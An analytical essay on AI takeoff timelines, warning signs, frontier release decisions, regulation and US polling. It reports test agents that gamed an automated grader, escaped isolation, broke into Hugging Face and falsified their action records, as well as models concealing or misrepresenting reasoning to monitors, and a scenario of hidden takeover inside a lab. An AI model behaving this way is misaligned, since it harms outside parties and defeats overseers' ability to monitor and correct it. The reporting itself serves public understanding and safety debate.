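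At the time, Erdil did not expect US economic growth to pass 5 per cent a year until about 2055 to 2060. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he still thought it would take decades for AI to do everything that people can do remotely. Full automation would presumably push growth well past 5 per cent, so his expectations have moved at least fifteen years earlier.

His predictions for the end of 2027 also count somewhat against the older argument. He expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam, and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Folding laundry is the sort of task that should be hard for AI according to Moravec's paradox. If robots can do it by then, the case for 2040 will depend more on his doubts about the software loop.

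The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought society needs a workable plan for AI, whichever of them is right about the date.

### When experiments take time

A superintelligence would still have to discover things nobody knows, which can require experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to examine how far intelligence can speed up such discoveries.

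A simulated researcher has a pool of untested ideas, only some of them useful, and tests one at a time. With probability s, the researcher picks the most useful idea available. Otherwise the choice is random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, then

chance that the next test succeeds = s + (1 − s) × r

Luuk sets s at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligence. The speed-up is the superintelligence's chance of success divided by the ordinary researcher's.

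| Share of ideas that are useful | Ordinary researcher's chance of success | Superintelligence's chance of success | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 10% | 90% | 9 times |

In the full simulation, the researcher uses up good ideas, and each discovery adds new ones to the pool. When Luuk left out the worthless ideas, the superintelligence finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary researcher, because almost anyone would have succeeded soon. When three quarters of the ideas were worthless, it finished 7.5 times as fast. Its advantage grew because the ordinary researcher needed nearly 100 steps instead of about 22, while the superintelligence needed 13 instead of 12.

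Luuk calls this a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. The prediction holds only if intelligence makes a large difference and the whole process is short. Intelligence makes a large difference where good ideas are rare and hard to recognise, but in the physical world those problems often take slow experiments to settle. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

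In the simulation of physical research, each test takes 100 units of time instead of one. Even a superintelligence that always chose the best idea needed 902 units, or about nine tests. If a test took a month, it would finish in nine or ten months, and the ordinary researcher would take roughly seven years. Luuk's result therefore counts against a takeoff lasting days, the scenario Luuk set out to challenge, but is compatible with one lasting months. Bostrom would call that moderate, though most governments would find it alarmingly fast.

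The ninefold ceiling follows from the values chosen for s, since 0.9 divided by 0.1 is 9. Nobody has measured s for human scientists. Luuk also tried a much weaker researcher, with s at 0.009. This raised the ceiling to 100, and the superintelligence was then up to 55 times as fast.

An even more important assumption is that a test takes the same time whoever designs it. A cleverer scientist might devise a quicker experiment, run fifty at once, or learn enough from one result to skip the next three, but the model doesn't allow for this. It also leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone and new inventions made by combining old ones, as Luuk acknowledges. Some ideas would still have to come after the results they depend on, and some processes can't be hurried, such as the growth of a tumour in a patient. Research must therefore take some minimum time, but we can't use the simulation to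 estimate it.

Luuk exempts purely digital work, where tests can be very fast. Most AI research is digital, although a shortage of chips and long training runs slow it down. The dilemma is therefore little help in predicting how soon AI could become superhuman at research or at other work on a computer. It applies mainly later, when AI tries to produce new medicines, materials and machines.

### From ability to a changed world

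The best-known argument for slow change is more about people and organisations than experiments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They describe four stages, each with its own speed limit, that come before a technology has its full effect: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms decide to use those products, and organisations, laws and habits change.

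In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they paid so little attention to recursive self-improvement. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. A more capable AI wouldn't by itself get the agencies, airlines and legislators to agree on a replacement.

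Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that people were already adopting AI extremely fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, and a survey in which 62 per cent of programmers already used it for coding. Narayanan's slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* give figures that seem to conflict with this. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

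These numbers are compatible because a lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Hours of use are a better indicator of economic change, and they were still low.

Clinical trials limit how much AI can speed up medicine, but that limit may not last. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Halving the testing time would save just as much, without better AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people tend to stop the discussion once they have identified clinical trials as the obstacle. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to study how institutions could remove such obstacles. The slow timetable therefore depends on institutional choices, and a country that badly wanted quick results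 might make different ones.

The argument from slow adoption also works better for benefits than for some dangers. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI can help its patients, but an AI strong enough to overthrow a government, which Christiano warned about, would not have to wait for businesses to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. Their case against this danger therefore depends on that claim and gets little support from the pace of adoption.

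### Limits that AI has already passed

Sceptics about AI have a poor record in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in 2025. The Navier–Stokes result followed in 2026, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude then helped shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

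People who dismissed language models as elaborate autocomplete, or who expected deep learning to hit a wall, were wrong about what these systems could do. The results are much weaker evidence against Tadepalli or Lambert. Success is easier to measure in mathematics than in any other field, because a computer can check a proof line by line. Lambert had already predicted that AI would excel there and in programming. An AI that outdid top experts at running a company or negotiating a treaty would be a comparable surprise for him.

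Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their position on self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that their argument would hold even if it happened. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan wrote that their framework was correct "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement made AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He still held that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor and colleagues said they took self-improvement seriously and would test for it regularly. They also saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

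Their forecast about everyday life has been more accurate. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. With a few weeks to go, AI has had no large effect on total employment or GDP. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so he saw no reason to think people are near the limit. A tournament could settle the prediction about forecasting within a few years, which makes it more useful than most claims in this debate.

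They say, though, that no technical breakthrough should count against their main thesis, because the thesis concerns how society responds to AI. Their position is consistent, but it means only slow-moving economic evidence can test the thesis. If a quick takeoff did happen, that evidence would arrive late.

### What survives of the sceptical case

People who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate AI research, then surpass people at nearly every mental task, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Dan Williams, a philosopher sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks the strongest objections show at most that each of these will happen more slowly, more unevenly or less completely, and not that AI is heading in a different direction.

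One of those objections is that the largest and fastest transformation in history is unlikely to happen in the next few years. This is a sensible place to start, since extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But Williams doesn't think this or any other sceptical argument is decisive. Sceptics therefore have to allow for the possibility that they are wrong, and he argues that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

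The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the argument about an intelligence explosion deserves so much attention. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, complains that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He had made the point in September, writing in a preface to Naam's essay that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related point that change can be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought.

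Smith is right that doubting an explosion is no reason to expect a familiar world. His date for godlike AI is the same as the median date for full automation given by Erdil, who is one of the sceptics. But the thirteen years between 2027 and 2040 would make a great difference to anyone who had to prepare. That is enough time to train a generation of safety researchers, pass a law and correct it twice, or finish an eight-year drug trial and act on the result.

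## Would anyone see it coming and be able to hold it back?

Extra years help only if people know they should be preparing. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people would wait for an unmistakable sign that AGI was close, and that no such sign would come before AGI itself.

### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students alone in the room reacted 75 per cent of the time. When three students sat together, only three groups out of eight reacted, though the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted 10 per cent of the time.

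If each student in a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have reacted in 98 per cent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reacted in three of the eight groups, which is about what we would expect if each student had only a 15 per cent chance of acting. Eight groups is a tiny sample, but Yudkowsky wrote that later versions of the experiment also showed large effects.

He thinks this happens because nobody wants to look frightened. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who look calm for the same reason. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AI. Each new result would worry some people, others would explain it away, and anyone who acted on it would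 risk embarrassment.

Yudkowsky doubted that experts would do much better. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

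Yudkowsky acknowledged that striking anecdotes like these leave out the many people who said "fifty years" and were right, but he argued that being decades away and being close feel the same to the person making the forecast. One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the player should expect to need twenty more, so even a correct estimate gives no warning that the 1 is about to come up.

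AI forecasts have been somewhat different. The AI Futures Project moved its dates much closer during 2026 as evidence came in, and forecasting panels now routinely answer the kind of question that silenced the conference. Their answers have often been too cautious, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about experts, but they have given some warning.

### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people slow to react to danger, but disagrees that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms often fail to overcome that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace suspects that when people do leave, they often do so because a school or employer has already decided that they must, in which case leaving doesn't show how frightened they are.

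People have also dealt with other dangers without any one event raising the alarm. A few people first worried about the ozone layer and investigated further, and countries started to ban the chemicals responsible after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. A few biologists' concerns about recombinant DNA led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed those concerns until the end. Grace expects concern about AI to build in the same uneven way, more slowly than it should but without total paralysis.

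Later research on bystanders is also more encouraging. The Skeptoid podcast describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90 per cent of the time. Intervention was most likely when the most people were present. This is compatible with the smoke experiment, because even if each bystander has only a 15 per cent chance of acting, there is a 90 per cent chance that someone in a crowd of fourteen will act.

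Many people have warned about superintelligence since Good and Vinge. Getting enough others to act is harder, because one cautious AI company can't stop a race among several.

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as partly an alarm, because it made the public aware of what AI could do and was followed by much more attention to safety. However, AI has passed several tests that people once proposed as signals of imminent AGI, and most of those people did not conclude that it was imminent.

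Grace's most practical suggestion is to build alarms. Someone who writes a rule long before an emergency has no reason to worry about looking scared, and the rule then gives others an excuse to act. AI companies' safety thresholds are an attempt at such an alarm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks, and many of these agents started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of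 agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The agents had already worked out how to get the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated marker would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the marker. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. In about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another, though only on a small scale. Some agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own results so that the other agents could learn from them.

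In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. That operation could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of how the company develops AI.

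Nobody has a way to measure a partial takeover, and the later steps require people to keep handing over work without noticing what has gone wrong. Cotra's narrower point is easier to defend: she is unsure whether there will be another warning as clear as this one. These agents were trying to fool an automated marker and made little effort to fool people. Agents that did try to fool people might leave less clear evidence.

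One reader of Cotra's post asked whether "rogue" was the right word for agents that were simply trying very hard to get a good score. That may well have been their motive, but an agent that breaks into another company to get a good score is dangerous even if "rogue" is the wrong word. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no internet connection. That would probably have prevented this attack, but agents need connections for much of the work companies want from them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

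The break-in had a mixed effect as a warning. OpenAI let outsiders investigate it, and concern grew through the summer and autumn. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew further attention to AI safety. In November, METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which added to the evidence. This looks much like the gradual build-up that Grace predicted.

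Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about the warning signs. After the summer's events, for example, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful. But Ball's argument is about where the story came from, and it gives no reason to dismiss the records of what the agents did.

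### Answers that may come too late

Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He also expects the most basic disputes about AI safety to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

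Irving does not claim that his figure is precise. Unresolved disputes alone don't make the odds even. He writes that the outcome depends on what AI can do, what motivates it and how people respond. If disaster required all three to go badly, and each were an independent coin flip, the chance of disaster would be one in eight. To reach 50 per cent, each would need about a 79 per cent chance of going badly.

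His argument about timing is stronger because it doesn't depend on the figure. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of an interview, Reed reports that Irving thinks companies' plans for keeping AI safe might work. But all the evidence for those plans comes from models still below human level in important respects. A method that works while people can check an AI's answers may fail with an AI whose answers they can't check, and nobody can test that directly until such an AI exists.

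A pause would give researchers time to look for methods they have reason to trust in advance, but it would not produce that test either. Irving wants a much broader range of theoretical and experimental work to find such methods. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but accepts that it might take 10 to 20, in which case researchers might get much of the time they need without a pause. Irving replies that waiting to find out how long it will take could use up the time available.

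### Who can see the strongest models?

An AI company's employees see its new models before the public does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic did not announce the model until April.

Outsiders learn about unreleased models, such as those Mills described, mainly from what the models produce. Anthropic's model became known for its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and outsiders learned something about OpenAI's from the Hugging Face attack.

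Outside assessors can see more, but on terms the company sets. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand complete records of agents' work and let them question staff. They spent six days at the company and took no payment. They discovered only on the fifth day how hard the agents had tried to tamper with their own records, so a four-day visit might have missed one of the most worrying findings.

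Wijk and colleagues also agreed to leave out earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the investigation's general scope and terms. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic redacted METR's study of Anthropic's research speed much more heavily, so how much the public can check depends on the company.

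According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would let investigators run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They could learn still more by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Much of this would take longer than six days and would require a company to share some of its most valuable secrets.

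Even full access might not give enough warning. For years, companies have checked models partly by reading the step-by-step reasoning the models write before answering. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models show less of this reasoning, and sometimes hide it or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If progress comes in a few large steps, an observer with complete records may still recognise a runaway only near its end.

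### Releasing a system too early

Many people fear that a company will build a superintelligence and release it unchecked. Companies usually release powerful models in stages to avoid something like this. A model may go first to employees, then outside testers, then selected customers and finally the public. More people look for faults at each stage, while the company can still withdraw the model. It can't do so if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then keep a copy.

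Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was very good at finding security flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Within weeks the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in some of the world's most important systems, faster than people could repair them. A public release would have let attackers search for the same flaws before the owners had fixed them.

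The episode is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes hold back a valuable product. But the decision was easier than one about superintelligence would be, because Anthropic could demonstrate the danger, knew who needed time to deal with it, and could put the model to good use in the meantime. With a system that may be deceiving its testers, a company might have only a suspicion to act on.

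Safety frameworks are meant to settle such decisions in advance. A company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and states which safeguards it will need once a model crosses one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. A model with "High" ability in an area such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

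In OpenAI's framework, one sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier pace, which would still be well below this threshold. Waiting months for confirmation is a weakness, because three months at five times the old pace brings 15 months' worth of progress before the company can say it has crossed the threshold. The framework partly allows for this by counting a superhuman research agent as an earlier sign.

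A framework is the kind of alarm Grace described, except that the company writes the rule, decides whether a model has triggered it, and can change the rule. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so a careless competitor could lead a more careful company to weaken its own protections.

Money adds to the pressure. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so it now answers to investors who may not welcome a long delay.

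A company that holds a model back also can't stop others from getting similar abilities for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best model with published weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap to unreleased models is presumably larger. If a company is nine months ahead of open-weight developers and spends a year testing a model, anyone may be able to download something similar before the testing ends. The testing would still make the company's own model safer, and defenders could use the time to prepare. But an executive who wants to release early can argue that delay will achieve little.

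### Harm without a release

Mills reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI employees had doubts about release. They had these doubts because the companies' strongest models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers had no technical solution. Some thought they could find one, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

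Mills attributes part of the problem to reinforcement learning. A model that earns rewards for passing tests may also learn to cheat on them, and a more capable model is better at cheating. The report relies on anonymous sources, who may be more worried than their colleagues, but neither company's response disputed their main concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

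Some employees want to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Outsiders would benefit through products for science, business and other fields, but wouldn't use the strongest models directly. This would make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but it would do much less about the danger that worries Cotra, because a hidden operation inside an AI company doesn't need customers. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

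The July break-in is the clearest example. It happened during an internal test, and one of the models involved was available only inside OpenAI, so no decision about a public release could have prevented it.

Internal models also do more and more of the companies' ordinary work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Another copy of Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. But if the model that writes the code and the model that checks it share a flaw, the check may miss the problems that matter most. If people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, Anthropic expects their reviews to become the bottleneck. The company would then have to slow the work down or rely more on AI to check AI.

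Theft could also defeat a developer's checks, since whoever stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safety rules. A year of testing would then have made only the company's own copy safer. Holding models back increases the risk of theft in one respect, because a model far ahead of anything on sale is a more attractive target.

Never releasing the strongest models would also give outsiders less warning. Independent researchers find many faults in public models by using them. If companies kept their best systems to themselves, the public could fall years behind without knowing it, and nearly all the evidence about those systems would come from the companies and the assessors they chose to admit.

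### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the broadest binding rules. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. An amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

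The Act does not require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. It also largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, the stage at which the July break-in happened.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers models that the public can't buy. But companies write their own frameworks and don't need permission to release a model. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

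Reporting deadlines may also be too long for the incidents they cover. California generally gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's agents went from their first message to a large-scale attack in less than three days. Reports on that timetable help officials learn from an incident but rarely arrive in time to stop it.

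Congress has not passed a law on the release of frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could also monitor how the companies use their own models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years.

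### Conditions for slowing down

No law makes companies stop, so they would have to slow down voluntarily, and each worries that its rivals would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory in which two sides would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Whether the name fits depends on what the companies want. In the invented scores below, a higher score means an outcome the company likes better.

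| What happens | Score for a company that mainly wants to win | Score for a company that mainly fears disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both companies race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

A company that mainly wants to win does better by racing, whether or not its rival slows down. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so only a penalty for racing will get the company to slow down, even if it has proof that its rival already has.

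The company that mainly fears disaster would rather slow down, provided that its rival does too. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down scores 3p on average, while racing scores 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Slowing down is better if p is above one half, so good verification could be enough. More rivals make this harder. If there are five rivals who decide independently, and all of them have to slow down, the company needs to be about 87 per cent sure of each one.

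Anthropic has said it would slow down on the condition that its rivals verifiably do the same. One would expect a company of the second kind to say this, but a company that wanted to win could make the same promise if it thought its rivals would never agree. Anthropic's statement to Mills goes further, because a company that holds back "even when it costs us" may have to do so alone. But Anthropic promised only that it may hold back.

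Support for a coordinated slowdown grew quickly in 2026. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI's Sam Altman later praised a proposal from the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

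The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, whereas Irving wants a pause now. Their request was easier to support because it committed nobody to stopping. It could also make a later agreement possible, since governments need to work out how to verify a slowdown before they can do so.

A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on all frontier AI companies to immediately negotiate a framework for pacing development that outside parties could verify. Its signatories did not want this to replace government action. To verify compliance, an outside party would need to know how much compute each company was using and whether its unreleased models were improving faster than it admitted. Anthropic's redactions and the limits on the OpenAI investigation suggest that the companies would have to grant much more access. The framework would also have to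 include developers in other countries, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, or American companies could say that their condition had not been met.

### How much of the fear fits the record?

The events of 2026 don't support the idea that a company would secretly build a superintelligence and release it the same day. Mills's sources say that internal models have yet to surpass people in virtually every field. More than a thousand people who build these systems have publicly asked for a way to slow them down, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for months, giving up possible sales. The public has had warnings, though it gets much of its information late and in edited form.

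The evidence much more strongly supports the fear that people could lose control of a system during development. OpenAI's agents escaped their test, attacked another company and tampered with the records of their actions. They were not superintelligent, and investigators could still reconstruct most of the attack. Licensing public releases is the most obvious remedy for the popular fear, but it would not have applied to these agents.

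## How does the expectation of a sudden arrival affect public anxiety?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and many say it could threaten human survival. But pollsters rarely ask whether they fear that smarter-than-human AI will arrive suddenly. In a 2025 survey that did ask, few respondents expected a sudden arrival, yet most wanted developers to hold superhuman AI back.

### What Americans tell pollsters

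On 24–28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought it was too fast and 8 per cent too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

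The AP-NORC poll came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, but its result may not be a reaction to the summer's news, because polls show no clear rise during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives almost the same figure, 63 per cent, for February. Another 16 per cent of Pew's respondents weren't sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent. YouGov got 71 per cent in May. The differences between the polls may come mostly from the answer options they offered.

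Questions about extinction give even more varied results. In September, Quinnipiac University asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent. Because the question says "could potentially", even someone who sees a 1 per cent chance of extinction can reasonably answer that they are concerned.

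The magazine The Argument asked a stricter question in its poll of 3,008 registered voters. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The poll ran in late May and early June, before the break-in, so opinion may have shifted by September. Even so, wording probably explains more of the 46-point gap than events do.

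Only 6 per cent of the voters who thought extinction likely listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters expected extinction and left AI off the list. These figures are hard to reconcile with *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article about a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. People can believe a frightening thing without feeling much fear from day to day. They may also leave AI off their list of political priorities because they don't expect politicians to do anything about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

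*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways, because wording matters so much. It leaves out polls that anyone could sign up to take, which can be badly biased. In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. The ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Pew introduced the question somewhat differently in 2021, but that seems unlikely to account for so large a change.

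People in other countries are more positive about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, explains that people in wealthy countries where many use AI daily tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". A superintelligence would arrive on the same day for everyone, so the date alone can't explain why people in some countries worry more than others. People in wealthy countries may have heard more about the danger, or feel they have more to lose.

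### Soon, sudden or unchecked?

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a better poll for separating these fears. It surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and described two kinds of AI to them. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled people across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

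The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 per cent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. About half also thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

The survey told respondents that many AI researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, but few respondents agreed that it would happen quickly. Consistent with this, their median dates for the two kinds of AI were about three years apart.

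Yet 64 per cent wanted developers to hold superhuman AI back until it was proven safe and controllable, or never to build it. If few people expected it to arrive suddenly, most of that 64 per cent must have had other reasons. This is the best available evidence that caution about superintelligence doesn't depend on expecting a sudden arrival.

The survey has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute, which published it, campaigns for controls on AI, and the survey's descriptions of the technology mentioned extreme risks as well as enormous benefits. Everyone read the same account of a possible leap, so the survey can't show how much that account affected their answers. A pollster could find out by telling a random half of the sample that the leap might take weeks and the other half that it might take decades, then comparing how worried the two groups were.

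The public's expectation that advanced AI will arrive soon is not new either. The table gives the date by which each survey's respondents, taken together, thought advanced AI was about as likely as not to arrive. The first row comes from GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, which describes a 2018 survey, and the second from Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

| Year of survey | What Americans forecast | Halfway date | Years ahead |
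|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | High-level machine intelligence | 2026 | 8 |
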